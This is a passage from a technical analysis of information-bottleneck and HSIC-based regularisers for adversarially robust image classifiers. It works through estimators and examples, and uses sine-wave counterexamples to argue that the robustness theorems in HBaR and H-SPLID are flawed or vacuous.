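$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y|f(X)+\epsilon)\big] + \frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|f(X) - \mu_Y\|^2\big]$$

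A large $\rho$ switches the penalty off. At $\rho = 0$, if the input determines the label, a powerful enough network should keep exactly the information needed for the label.

Fischer and Alemi convert an existing classifier with a few changes. They replace its last layer with one that outputs $d$ numbers, add standard Gaussian noise to them, and put a linear classifier on top. The only other new parameters are the $d$ coordinates of each class mean.

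A small example shows why CEB is called a tighter approximation to the information bottleneck than VIB. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the encoder has one output. It maps every image in one class to −3 and every image in the other to 3, then adds noise of variance 1. The representation contains no information about the image except its class, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. VIB's penalty is 4.5 nats, and it would fall if the two classes moved closer together. CEB's penalty is zero, which is exactly $I(X;Z|Y)$. CEB can therefore pull the images of a class together without pulling the classes towards each other.

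The noise also sets a fixed scale for distances between representations. If a CEB encoder shrank all its outputs, the noise would make the classes harder to tell apart and the cross-entropy loss would rise. Without the noise at test time, however, the layer is deterministic, and its mutual information with the input is no longer the quantity that training limited.

### Estimating HSIC from a batch

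HSIC needs neither noise nor a model of $p(z)$. It can be estimated from the $m$ examples in a training batch by comparing them in pairs. Let $K_X$ be the $m \times m$ table of kernel similarities between inputs and $K_Z$ the same table for representations. The estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H)}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

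Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace then sums the entry-by-entry products of the two tables.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand with linear kernels and four examples. Let the inputs be $x = (-1,-1,1,1)$. The inputs and all the representations below average zero, so $H$ changes nothing, and the trace equals $\big(\sum_i x_i z_i\big)^2$:

| Representation $z$ | $\sum_i x_i z_i$ | Estimated HSIC |
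|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 4 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.16/9 ≈ 0.018 |

The activations in the last row are those in the first divided by ten. Their estimated HSIC is a hundred times smaller, but they distinguish the inputs just as well, and the next layer can restore the original values by multiplying its weights by ten. With a fixed kernel, a network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations, without discarding information or changing its predictions. This is also possible with a Gaussian kernel, because HSIC still falls with the square of the activations' size when they are small compared with the kernel's width.

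Small batches also introduce error. In a batch of four, there are six ways to arrange two −1s and two 1s in $z$. If each is equally likely regardless of $x$, the estimates average 0.59 even though the variables are independent. The same calculation for a balanced batch of 128 gives 0.008, so the error is minor at the batch sizes used in practice.

The estimator also shows how the penalty affects each pair of examples. After centring, an entry of $K_X$ is positive if two inputs are more alike than average and negative if they are less so. Lowering HSIC therefore makes the representations of similar inputs less similar and those of dissimilar inputs more similar. This is an odd objective for a robust classifier, because an attacked image is very similar to the original.

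### Training one layer at a time

Ma and colleagues designed the HSIC bottleneck to train networks without backpropagation, and robustness to attacks was not among their aims. Each layer $j$ has its own objective:

$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(X,Z_j) - \beta\,\mathrm{nHSIC}(Y,Z_j)$$

For each batch, the algorithm goes through the layers in order. It computes each layer's output, takes the gradient of that layer's objective with respect to its weights alone, and updates them. No error signal travels back from later layers. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 500, so the label term has far more weight than the penalty.

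This training does not determine which output corresponds to which class. In some runs, each class activated a different output, so Ma and colleagues could match outputs to classes afterwards. In the other runs, they froze the network and trained one extra layer on top with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The "n" in nHSIC stands for normalised. Writing $\bar K$ for a centred kernel table, the normalised version is

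$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(X,Z) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde K_X \tilde K_Z\big), \qquad \tilde K = \bar K\,(\bar K + \varepsilon m I)^{-1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Normalisation largely closes the rescaling loophole. In the four-point example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, shrinking $z$ tenfold lowers nHSIC by about 0.1%, compared with 99% for the plain estimator. The activations would have to shrink about 316-fold to halve it.

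But a very small $\varepsilon$ causes the same problem as mutual information. If the inputs in a batch are all different, their representations are all different and the kernels are Gaussian, then nHSIC approaches $m - 1$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, whatever the layer does. Much like the bin width earlier, $\varepsilon$ determines how close two representations must be for the measure to treat them as alike.

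The kernel's width also affects which relationships HSIC detects. Ma and colleagues use $\exp\big(-\|a-b\|^2/(2\sigma^2 d)\big)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma = 5$, so the width is $5\sqrt{d}$. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, two random points are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, and their similarity is $e^{-0.04} \approx 0.96$. The kernel therefore gives nearly all pairs a similar value, and plain HSIC responds mainly to linear relationships.

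In the first toy problem, the sign of the input (−1 or 1) and its size (1 or 3) have equal HSIC under the match-or-no-match kernel, but with Gaussian kernels of width 5, HSIC is about nine times larger for the sign. Ma and colleagues found that combining three networks, with kernel widths $\sigma$ of 1, 5 and 10, worked better than using any single width, and concluded that one width does not capture all the dependence.

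### HBaR: every layer at once

HBaR trains all the layers together by backpropagation. For a network with $M$ layers, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_x \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j)$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch through the network and store every layer's output.
2. Compute the kernel tables for the inputs, the labels and each layer.
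3. Estimate the HSIC terms and add them to the cross-entropy loss.
4. Backpropagate through the whole sum and update all the weights together.

The penalty uses Gaussian kernels of width $5\sqrt{d}$ for the inputs and representations, as Ma and colleagues do, and a linear kernel for the labels, which equals 1 when two examples share a label and 0 otherwise. With the plain estimator, computing the HSIC terms takes $O(Mm^2d)$ operations per batch, where $d$ is now the size of the widest layer. Doubling the batch size quadruples this number, but the computation parallelises well, and Wang and colleagues describe the extra time as small.

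Joint training gives much higher accuracy on clean images than layer-by-layer training. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, HBaR reached 95.27% and the layer-by-layer method reached 59.18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a deep network trained without backpropagation may fail to pass what it has learned from one layer to the next.

The weights vary widely between settings. Wang and colleagues chose them by performance on a validation set:

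| Setting | $\lambda_x$ | $\lambda_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean images only | 1 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, clean images only | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| MNIST with PGD training | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 with PGD training | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 with TRADES or MART | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

In the adversarial settings, only the main loss uses perturbed images. The HSIC terms still use the clean ones.

These weights determine whether the plain estimator's rescaling loophole lowers the loss, because shrinking the activations reduces the label term too. Suppose that in the four-point example the labels equal the inputs, so both HSIC terms are 16/9. With the CIFAR-10 weights for clean training, the two terms together contribute −0.078 to the loss. Shrinking $z$ tenfold changes this to −0.0008, which raises the loss. With the weights for PGD training on MNIST, the contribution is 0.0036, and the same shrinking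 removes nearly all of it, which lowers the loss.

It is unclear whether the loophole affected Wang and colleagues' experiments, because their reported values do not fit the estimator in their paper. With their kernels, every similarity lies between 0 and 1, so plain HSIC cannot rise much above 1. They report values as high as 56.38 for dependence on the input and 9.00 for dependence on the label. Normalised HSIC can reach such values, and with ten classes its maximum for the label is 9. They also built their code on Ma and colleagues' framework, so they probably used the normalised version. If so, shrinking activations would have done little to lower the penalty, but the theorems in their paper concern a different quantity from the one they trained on. The amount of computation would differ too, because Ma and colleagues' reference code takes $O(m^3)$ operations to normalise HSIC.

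### Choosing layers and removing channels

HBaR treats all layers alike, but Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, penalise only some of them and add a filter. Their loss has the same form as HBaR's. They write it with mutual information but compute HSIC, because mutual information is hard to estimate.

The layers to penalise are chosen by training a separate network for each hidden layer, with the penalty on that layer alone, and testing it with PGD. A layer is called "robust" and included in the final loss if its network is clearly more accurate under attack than one trained with cross-entropy alone. For VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, this method selected the last block of convolutional layers and the first two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 35.86% with the penalty on the selected layers and 25.61% with it on all layers.

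The final training run may use only clean images, but the choice of layers depends on attack results. Choosing them also requires one extra training run per layer, which offsets some of the compute saved by avoiding adversarial training. A layer where the penalty only obfuscated the gradients would score as well on a PGD-based test as one where it brought real robustness.

The filter acts on the output of the last convolutional layer, which has many channels, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. Xu and colleagues estimate how strongly each channel depends on the label and set the 5% that depend on it least to zero. They think these channels are noise and that the classifier works better without them.

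Scoring channels one by one can miss information that they contain jointly. Suppose two channels independently take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither channel alone depends on the label, so the filter would remove both among the first, although together they determine the label. Like the label term, the filter favours fragile channels that predict the label well.

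### Other kernel-based measures

HSIC is not the only measure of dependence that a trainer can compute from kernel tables. Matrix-based Rényi entropy treats a table as if it described a probability distribution. For a kernel that scores each item's similarity to itself as 1, let $A = K/m$. The entropy of order 2 is

$$S_2(A) = -\log_2 \mathrm{tr}(A^2)$$

Applying the same formula to the entry-by-entry product of two variables' kernel tables gives their joint entropy. Dependence is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, as with ordinary mutual information. For a batch of the toy problem's four inputs, the match-or-no-match kernel gives an entropy of 2 bits for the inputs, 1 bit for their signs and 2 bits for the pair. The dependence between input and sign is therefore $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$ bit, the same as their mutual information.

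The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence compares the joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$ with the one they would have if they were independent:

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}} = -\log_2 \frac{\big(\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,p(x)\,p(z)\big)^2}{\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)^2\; \sum_{x,z} p(x)^2p(z)^2}$$

The measure is zero only if the two distributions match. In the toy problem, it equals 2 bits for a copy of the input and 1 bit for the sign, again the same as mutual information. For continuous variables, the sums become integrals, which kernels can estimate from a batch.

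Neither measure needs VIB's standard Gaussian or CEB's class means, but both need a kernel width. If that width is fixed, both measures fall towards zero as the activations shrink.

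## What do the HSIC theorems prove about adversarial sensitivity?

A low HSIC between inputs and representations protects a classifier only if it limits how much an attacker can change the output. Wang and colleagues offer two theorems to show that it does. Theorem 1 bounds the variance of the network's output in terms of $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$. Theorem 2 assumes Gaussian inputs and bounds the average change in the output when a small perturbation moves every input.

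Neither theorem justifies the penalty. Theorem 1 is false, and a sine wave is a counterexample. Theorem 2 is true, but only because one of its factors grows without limit as the radius shrinks, so it holds for robust and fragile networks alike. A correct version of Theorem 1 includes a measure of how rapidly the network varies, and bounding that measure would limit what an attacker could do even without HSIC.

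### Measuring how rapidly a function varies

A kernel scores the similarity of two items, but it also generates a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of the form

$$s(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(p_i, x)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, each term is a bump centred on the point $p_i$. The RKHS norm of the sum is the square root of

$$\|s\|_{\mathcal F}^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(p_i,p_j)$$

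and the full RKHS also contains the limits of such sums, as long as the norm stays finite.

The maximum norm, $\|s\|_\infty$, is simply the largest absolute value that the function takes. The RKHS norm is more demanding. For a Gaussian kernel of width $w$, any function in the RKHS satisfies

$$|s(x)| \le \|s\|_{\mathcal F}, \qquad |s(x)-s(x')| \le \|s\|_{\mathcal F}\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')} \le \|s\|_{\mathcal F}\,\frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{w}$$

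A function with a small RKHS norm therefore has small values and varies slowly, whereas a small maximum norm guarantees only small values. Suppose $w = 1$ and a function climbs from −1 to 1. Its RKHS norm is at least 20 if it climbs over a distance of 0.1, and at least 200 if it climbs over a distance of 0.01, but its maximum norm can be 1 in both cases.

Gaussian kernels are also universal, which means that on a closed and bounded domain, the RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any given continuous function. But a closer approximation may need a much larger RKHS norm, and some continuous functions are not in the RKHS. Every function in a Gaussian RKHS is smooth, so the RKHS excludes functions with kinks, including nearly all networks with ReLU activations.

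### The two theorems

Wang and colleagues treat a classifier with a single output, $h(x) = g(f(x))$, where $Z = f(X)$ can be any intermediate layer. They make two assumptions:

- The network $h$ and its later part $g$ are continuous, and their absolute values never exceed $M_{\mathcal X}$ and $M_{\mathcal Z}$.
- The kernels for $X$ and $Z$ are universal, and the functions in their RKHSs, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$, never exceed $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$ in absolute value.

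All four constants are maximum norms. Theorem 1 is the inequality

$$\sup_\theta \mathrm{Var}\big(h_\theta(X)\big) \le \kappa\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z), \qquad \kappa = \frac{M_{\mathcal X}}{M_{\mathcal F}}\cdot\frac{M_{\mathcal Z}}{M_{\mathcal G}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the $d$ input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For every perturbation $\delta$ within the radius $r$,

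$$\mathbb{E}\big[|h(X+\delta)-h(X)|\big] \le \frac{r\sqrt{-2\log o(1)}\; d\, M_{\mathcal Z}}{\sigma M_{\mathcal F}M_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r)$$

Here $o(1)$ stands for any quantity that tends to zero as $r$ does, and $o(r)$ for one that becomes negligible compared with $r$.

Even if both inequalities were correct, they would not establish adversarial robustness. In Theorem 2, the attacker applies the same perturbation to every input, whereas the robust loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ allows a different perturbation for each input, which is a much stronger attack.

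Theorem 1 bounds how much the output varies across the whole population of inputs, and does not involve perturbations. A useful classifier's output has to vary: if it is −1 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, its variance is 1, however robust the classifier is. The two classifiers in the first toy problem, with thresholds at 0 and 0.9, have the same output variance but different robust accuracies.

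A separate problem is that the supremum in Theorem 1 is over all possible weights, while $Z$ comes from one particular setting of them. If a layer outputs a constant under that setting, HSIC is zero, and the inequality would then imply that every network with that architecture has a constant output. The sensible reading is that the theorem relates the HSIC and the variance of the same network, and the rest of the analysis uses that reading.

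### How HSIC bounds a covariance

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from the fact that HSIC limits the covariance between functions of $X$ and functions of $Z$. The link is an object called the cross-covariance operator, $C$, which satisfies

$$\langle s,\, C t\rangle_{\mathcal F} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(s(X),t(Z)\big)$$

for every $s$ in $\mathcal F$ and $t$ in $\mathcal G$. One can think of $C$ as the table of covariances whose squared entries HSIC adds up. Its Hilbert-Schmidt norm is the square root of that sum, so HSIC, as Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced it, is the square of that norm. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

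$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(X),t(Z)\big) \le \|s\|_{\mathcal F}\,\|t\|_{\mathcal G}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)}$$

Wang and colleagues begin instead with

$$\sup_{s\in\mathcal F,\;t\in\mathcal G}\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(X),t(Z)\big) \le \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$$

which lacks both the square root and the two norms.

A simple example shows that the inequality needs the missing square root. Let $X$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let $Z = 0.1X$, and use linear kernels, for which the functions $s(x)=x$ and $t(z)=z$ have norm 1. The covariance of $s(X)$ and $t(Z)$ is 0.1, and HSIC is the square of that, 0.01, so the covariance exceeds HSIC but equals $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$.

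The error predates HBaR. Greenfeld and Shalit, whom Wang and colleagues cite for the covariance bound, define HSIC as the squared norm but omit the square root when they state the bound. The constrained covariance, which Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, shows why the root is needed. It is the largest covariance available to functions with RKHS norms of at most 1, and it equals the largest singular value of $C$. The square root of HSIC is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the constrained covariance.

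On its own, this error would only weaken the theorem. An HSIC of 0.0001 would limit covariances to 0.01 instead of 0.0001, but a lower HSIC would still give a tighter limit.

### The missing measure of complexity

Leaving out the norms is a more serious problem. Multiplying $s$ by 10 multiplies the covariance by 10 but leaves HSIC unchanged, so a bound of this kind must restrict the size of $s$. Greenfeld and Shalit restrict the RKHS norm, and write that their constant $M_{\mathcal F}$ "acts as a measure of complexity" of the function they want to learn, which in their case is the true relationship between inputs and labels.

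Wang and colleagues cite the same lemma but restrict the maximum norm, so the constant no longer depends on complexity. In their version, $M_{\mathcal X}$ is the same for a network that rises once from −1 to 1 over the whole range of inputs and one that oscillates between those values thousands of times.

The assumption that every function in an RKHS stays below $M_{\mathcal F}$ also can't hold literally. If a function belongs to an RKHS, so does a million times that function. The theorem must therefore refer to some smaller set of functions, and neither of the natural choices works:

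- If the set contains every RKHS function with a maximum norm of at most $M_{\mathcal F}$, it can approximate any continuous function within that limit. But its members can have arbitrarily large RKHS norms, so HSIC does not bound their covariances.
- If the set contains only functions below a fixed RKHS norm, HSIC does bound their covariances. But the set no longer approximates every continuous function, and the network may be far from all of its members.

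The proof needs both properties at once. Its Lemma 5 obtains them by treating functions that the RKHS can approximate as if they belonged to it. But functions in the RKHS can come arbitrarily close to a function outside it, just as fractions come arbitrarily close to $\sqrt 2$. Wang and colleagues then substitute $h$ for $s$ and $g$ for $t$. Since $g(Z)$ is the network's output, the covariance becomes $\mathrm{Var}(h(X))$, and Theorem 1 follows.

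The substitution itself is sound. If $h$ belongs to $\mathcal F$ and $g$ to $\mathcal G$, the correct covariance bound gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(X)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(h(X),g(Z)\big) \le \|h\|_{\mathcal F}\,\|g\|_{\mathcal G}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)}$$

This theorem is valid, but it gives little support for the penalty. The HBaR loss has no term for either norm. If training kept $\|h\|_{\mathcal F}$ small, the earlier inequality for $|s(x)-s(x')|$, which does not involve HSIC, would already limit how much any perturbation of any input could change the output. HBaR's input kernel has width $5\sqrt d$, and a perturbation within radius $r$ has length at most $r\sqrt d$, so the output could change by at most $\|h\|_{\mathcal F}\,r/5$. For a norm of 10 and a radius of 8/255, that is 0.063.

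The sound inequality can also be read in the opposite direction. Rearranged, it is

$$\|h\|_{\mathcal F}\,\|g\|_{\mathcal G} \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h(X))}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)}}$$

A useful classifier has to keep its output variance up. If the penalty cuts HSIC to a hundredth of its value while the variance stays the same, the smallest possible product of the norms becomes ten times larger. The inequality does not determine how this increase is split between the norms of $g$ and $h$. If the layer has only shrunk its activations, the norm of $g$ grows and the network's decisions are unchanged. But if the norm of $h$ grows, the output can vary more rapidly with the input.

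### A sine wave with almost no HSIC

Let $X$ be a standard normal variable, and let the representation and the output both be

$$Z = h(X) = \sin(kX)$$

so that $g$ leaves its input unchanged. Larger values of $k$ make the wave oscillate faster. The function is continuous and never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so it meets the assumptions about the network. ReLU networks can imitate it closely with a zigzag.

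With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for $X$ and a linear kernel for $Z$, HSIC has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt 3}\left(e^{-k^2/3}-e^{-k^2}\right)$$

The formula comes from writing the product of two sines as a difference of cosines and averaging over two independent inputs. As $k$ grows, HSIC falls to zero extremely fast, while the variance, $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2k^2})$, rises to 1/2.

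An attacker who adds $\pi/k$ to the input moves the wave by half a period and reverses its sign. The output changes by $2|\sin(kX)|$, which averages about $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ once $k$ is large. The required shift becomes smaller and smaller, but the damage does not:

| $k$ | Shift, $\pi/k$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ | Output variance | Mean change in output | RKHS norm needed to come within 0.1 of $h$ |
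|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.16 | at least 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.014 | 0.50 | 1.27 | at least 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.000069 | 0.50 | 1.27 | at least 51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | $9.6\times10^{-16}$ | 0.50 | 1.27 | at least 13 million |

The maximum norm of $h$ is 1 or just below 1 in every row, so Theorem 1 requires HSIC to stay above a fixed positive multiple of the variance. HSIC tends to zero and the variance does not, so the theorem fails for large $k$, for any finite, positive $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$. If both are 1, as they are for functions with RKHS norms of at most 1 under these kernels, the theorem fails in every row of the table.

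The last column gives the smallest RKHS norm that the correct covariance bound allows for a close approximation to the sine wave, which is not itself in the Gaussian RKHS. The maximum norm does not reflect this size. If $s$ stays within 0.1 of $h$ everywhere, its covariance with $Z$ is at least the variance of $h$ minus a tenth of the standard deviation. Dividing this by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$ gives the figures in the column. For $k = 10$, HSIC is tiny, so the norm has to be enormous.

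The linear kernel simplifies the algebra, but Theorem 1 assumes universal kernels for both variables. Replacing the linear kernel with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 roughly halves HSIC once $k$ is 3 or more, which makes the failure slightly worse. The limit is the same for any bounded, continuous kernels. When the wave oscillates many times within a short interval, knowing roughly where $X$ lies reveals almost nothing about $Z$, so HSIC with smooth kernels is close to zero even though $X$ determines $Z$ completely.

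The fast sine wave is an extreme case of the odd incentive in the HSIC estimator, which falls when similar inputs get less similar representations. A low $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ does not rule out such behaviour, and Theorem 1 depends on HSIC alone. Trained networks need not behave this way, and the cross-entropy loss and label term may discourage it.

### From covariance to gradients

Theorem 2 is closer to what an attacker does, because it concerns changes to the input. Its proof has five steps:

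1. **Clip the inputs.** A Gaussian coordinate $X_i$ has no upper limit, but the covariance bound in the paper applies only to bounded functions. Wang and colleagues therefore replace $X_i$ with $t_i(X)$, which equals $X_i$ between $-R$ and $R$ and stays at the nearer limit outside that range.
2. **Apply the covariance bound.** With $t_i$ and $g$ as the two functions, this gives $\mathrm{Cov}(t_i(X),h(X)) \le \frac{RM_{\mathcal Z}}{M_{\mathcal F}M_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$.
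3. **Account for the clipping.** Replacing $t_i(X)$ with $X_i$ again raises the covariance by at most $\frac{2M_{\mathcal X}\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is small if $R$ is several times $\sigma$.
4. **Turn the covariance into a slope.** Stein's identity for Gaussian inputs equates $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,h(X))$ with $\sigma^2$ times the average of $\partial h/\partial x_i$.
5. **Turn slopes into changes.** A first-order Taylor expansion bounds the change in output by $r$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, plus a remainder of order $o(r)$.

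Both errors in the covariance bound carry over to Step 2. Step 4 is correct and is the most useful idea in the proof. The derivative of the Gaussian density at $x_i$ is the density multiplied by $-x_i/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts replaces a derivative of $h$ with a factor of $x_i/\sigma^2$. The covariance between an input coordinate and the output therefore gives information about the network's slope.

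However, it reveals only the average slope, in which positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, the function $|x|$ has slope −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. For a standard normal input, its average slope is zero, but the average size of its slope is 1. Capping the function far enough from zero makes it bounded and changes these averages as little as we like.

Between steps 4 and 5, Wang and colleagues move from one quantity to the other. They first bound the average slope from above. They then point out that the same derivation works for $-h$, which is true and supplies a bound from below. Together the two bounds limit the absolute value of the average:

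$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial h(X)}{\partial x_i}\Big]\Big|$$

But the next line of the proof has the absolute value inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big|\frac{\partial h(X)}{\partial x_i}\Big|\Big]$$

The average absolute slope is never smaller than the average slope and can be far larger. For the sine wave with $k = 3$, the average slope is $3e^{-4.5} \approx 0.033$, while the average absolute slope is about 1.91. If $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$ are both 1 and the clipping limit is $R = 2.5$, the claimed upper bound is only 0.071.

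Without this error, and with the missing root and norms included in the bound, steps 1 to 4 would limit the average signed change in the output when one small perturbation shifts all the inputs. That average is zero if the perturbation raises half the outputs by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. An attacker on a two-class problem wants this pattern, with outputs falling for inputs labelled "plus" and rising for those labelled "minus". Limiting the average therefore does very little to rule out a successful attack.

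The Gaussian assumption also describes photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The version of Stein's identity that Wang and colleagues quote does allow for correlated inputs. In any direction where the inputs vary independently of the other directions, the average slope equals their covariance with the output divided by their variance. Differences between neighbouring pixels vary little, so this variance is small. If it is 0.0001, a covariance limit of 0.01 gives a slope limit of 100. The bound is therefore loosest for perturbations unlike the usual variation in the data, and an attacker is free to choose such perturbations.

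### A bound that holds for almost every network

Given these errors, one might expect Theorem 2 to be false. It is true because of the way the proof ends. Step 3 leaves an error that doesn't shrink with HSIC, and the only way to remove it is to let the clipping limit $R$ grow. Wang and colleagues set

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{-2\log \eta(r)}$$

where $\eta(r)$ is any positive function that tends to zero with $r$. The theorem writes this function as $o(1)$. The clipping error then becomes proportional to $r\,\eta(r)$, which counts as $o(r)$ and disappears into the remainder. But $R$ also multiplies HSIC in the main term, and it now grows without limit as $r$ falls.

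For a single trained network, we can divide both sides of the theorem's inequality by $r$ and let $r$ tend to zero. The average change divided by $r$ then tends to a finite number if the network's average absolute slope is finite. The other side is a positive constant times $\sqrt{-2\log\eta(r)}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$, which tends to infinity unless HSIC is exactly zero. The inequality therefore holds automatically for every small enough radius. It holds for the sine wave at any $k$, and it would still hold if we replaced HSIC with any other positive number.

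The factor grows slowly as the radius shrinks. If $\eta(r) = r$, it is 2.6 at a radius of 8/255 and 5.3 at a radius of one millionth. Ignoring the growth and evaluating the theorem at the radius of interest does not rescue it, because the remainder $o(r)$ then has no stated size. For the sine wave, the first-order Taylor expansion is accurate only when the perturbation is much smaller than $1/k$, and the same problem arises in any network whose slope changes quickly.

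The main term would be uninformative even if the remainder were zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the bound at a radius of 8/255 is about 1,000 times HSIC when $\sigma = 0.25$, $\eta(r) = r$ and the constants $M_{\mathcal Z}$, $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$ all equal 1. An output between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2 anyway, so the bound is informative only if HSIC is below 0.002.

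Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Theorem 2. If HSIC is small enough compared with $1/\sqrt{-2\log o(1)}$, they write, "the output is almost constant under small input perturbations". For a single network, HSIC doesn't depend on $r$, whereas the threshold tends to zero, so the condition requires HSIC to be exactly zero. With universal kernels on a bounded domain, that makes $X$ and $Z$ independent. A deterministic layer must then output a constant, which leaves the network unable to classify anything.

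In the other reading, the network changes with the radius, and the sine wave is a counterexample. With $k = \pi/r$, a perturbation of size $r$ always reverses the output. As $r$ shrinks, HSIC falls roughly like $e^{-\pi^2/(3r^2)}$, much faster than $1/\sqrt{-2\log r}$, so the condition holds. But the average change in the output stays near 1.27, so its ratio to $r$ tends to infinity, while the conclusion requires that ratio to tend to zero. The proof fails because the Taylor remainder depends on the network and does not vanish at the same rate for all networks.

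### The H-SPLID theorem

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a later method from an overlapping team, has a more ambitious guarantee. It uses a learned mask to divide the coordinates of a representation into a salient part, $Z_s$, and a non-salient part, $Z_n$, and the classifier's last layer receives only $Z_s$. The loss penalises dependence between the input and $Z_s$, and between the label and $Z_n$ so that information about the label ends up in $Z_s$. Two further terms pull together the salient representations within each class and the non-salient representations across the whole dataset.

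Their theorem covers $c$ classes instead of a single output. It assumes that:

- the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution restricted to a ball of radius $R$;
- the encoder $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input;
- no weight in the final linear layer exceeds $B$ in absolute value;
- the mask keeps $s$ coordinates.

For any rule $\delta(x)$ that perturbs each input by a distance of at most $r$,

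$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(X+\delta(X))-h(X)\|_2\big] \le \frac{rRB\sqrt{cs}\,\big(LR+\|f(0)\|_2\big)}{\sigma^2K_{\mathcal F}K_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s)+o(r)$$

The constants $K_{\mathcal F}$ and $K_{\mathcal G}$ have the same role as $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$. The bound shrinks if either HSIC or the number of salient coordinates falls, which would link robustness to both parts of the method. Unlike Theorem 2, the bound also covers attacks that tailor the perturbation to each input.

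Miklautz and colleagues avoid one of HBaR's four problems and partly avoid another. They replace the factor that grows without limit with a fixed truncation radius, so the inequality no longer holds automatically. Their appendix also defines HSIC as the unsquared norm of the cross-covariance operator, which supplies the missing square root. But the estimator given beside that definition is for the squared quantity, and their experiments use a normalised measure so that scale doesn't affect the penalty. The theorem is therefore still about a different quantity from the one that training lowers.

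The other two problems remain. Miklautz and colleagues again bound every function in the RKHS by its maximum value. They are more careful than Wang and colleagues about approximation, and show only that the closure of the RKHS contains the bounded continuous functions they need. But they take the closure in the maximum norm, so the RKHS norms of the approximations can still grow without limit. They also bound the absolute values of the average slopes and then use the result as a bound on the average size of the whole gradient. This step appears explicitly in the proof of a corollary, with the inequality in the wrong direction.

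The sine wave is a counterexample to the theorem itself. Take $h(x) = \sin(10x)$, a standard normal input truncated at $R = 8$, and kernels for which $K_{\mathcal F}$ and $K_{\mathcal G}$ are 1. There is one output and one salient coordinate, with $L = 10$ and $B = 1$. The unsquared HSIC is about $3.1\times10^{-8}$, so the main term of the bound is roughly $0.00002r$. For small $r$, an attacker who moves each input in the direction of the slope changes the output by about $6.4r$ on average. The remainder $o(r)$ can't account for the difference, because it becomes negligible compared with $r$ as $r$ shrinks.

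The corollary bounds the probability that a random input falls in what Miklautz and colleagues call the salient-active region, where the network has a steep slope. For the same sine wave, the bound on the probability of a slope steeper than 1 is about 0.002%, since the remainder is negligible at this truncation radius, but the true probability is about 94%.

Truncating the distribution adds a boundary term to Stein's identity. The proof drops this term because it vanishes as $R$ grows. But the theorem is about a fixed $R$, and the dropped term contributes an amount proportional to $r$, which is not $o(r)$.

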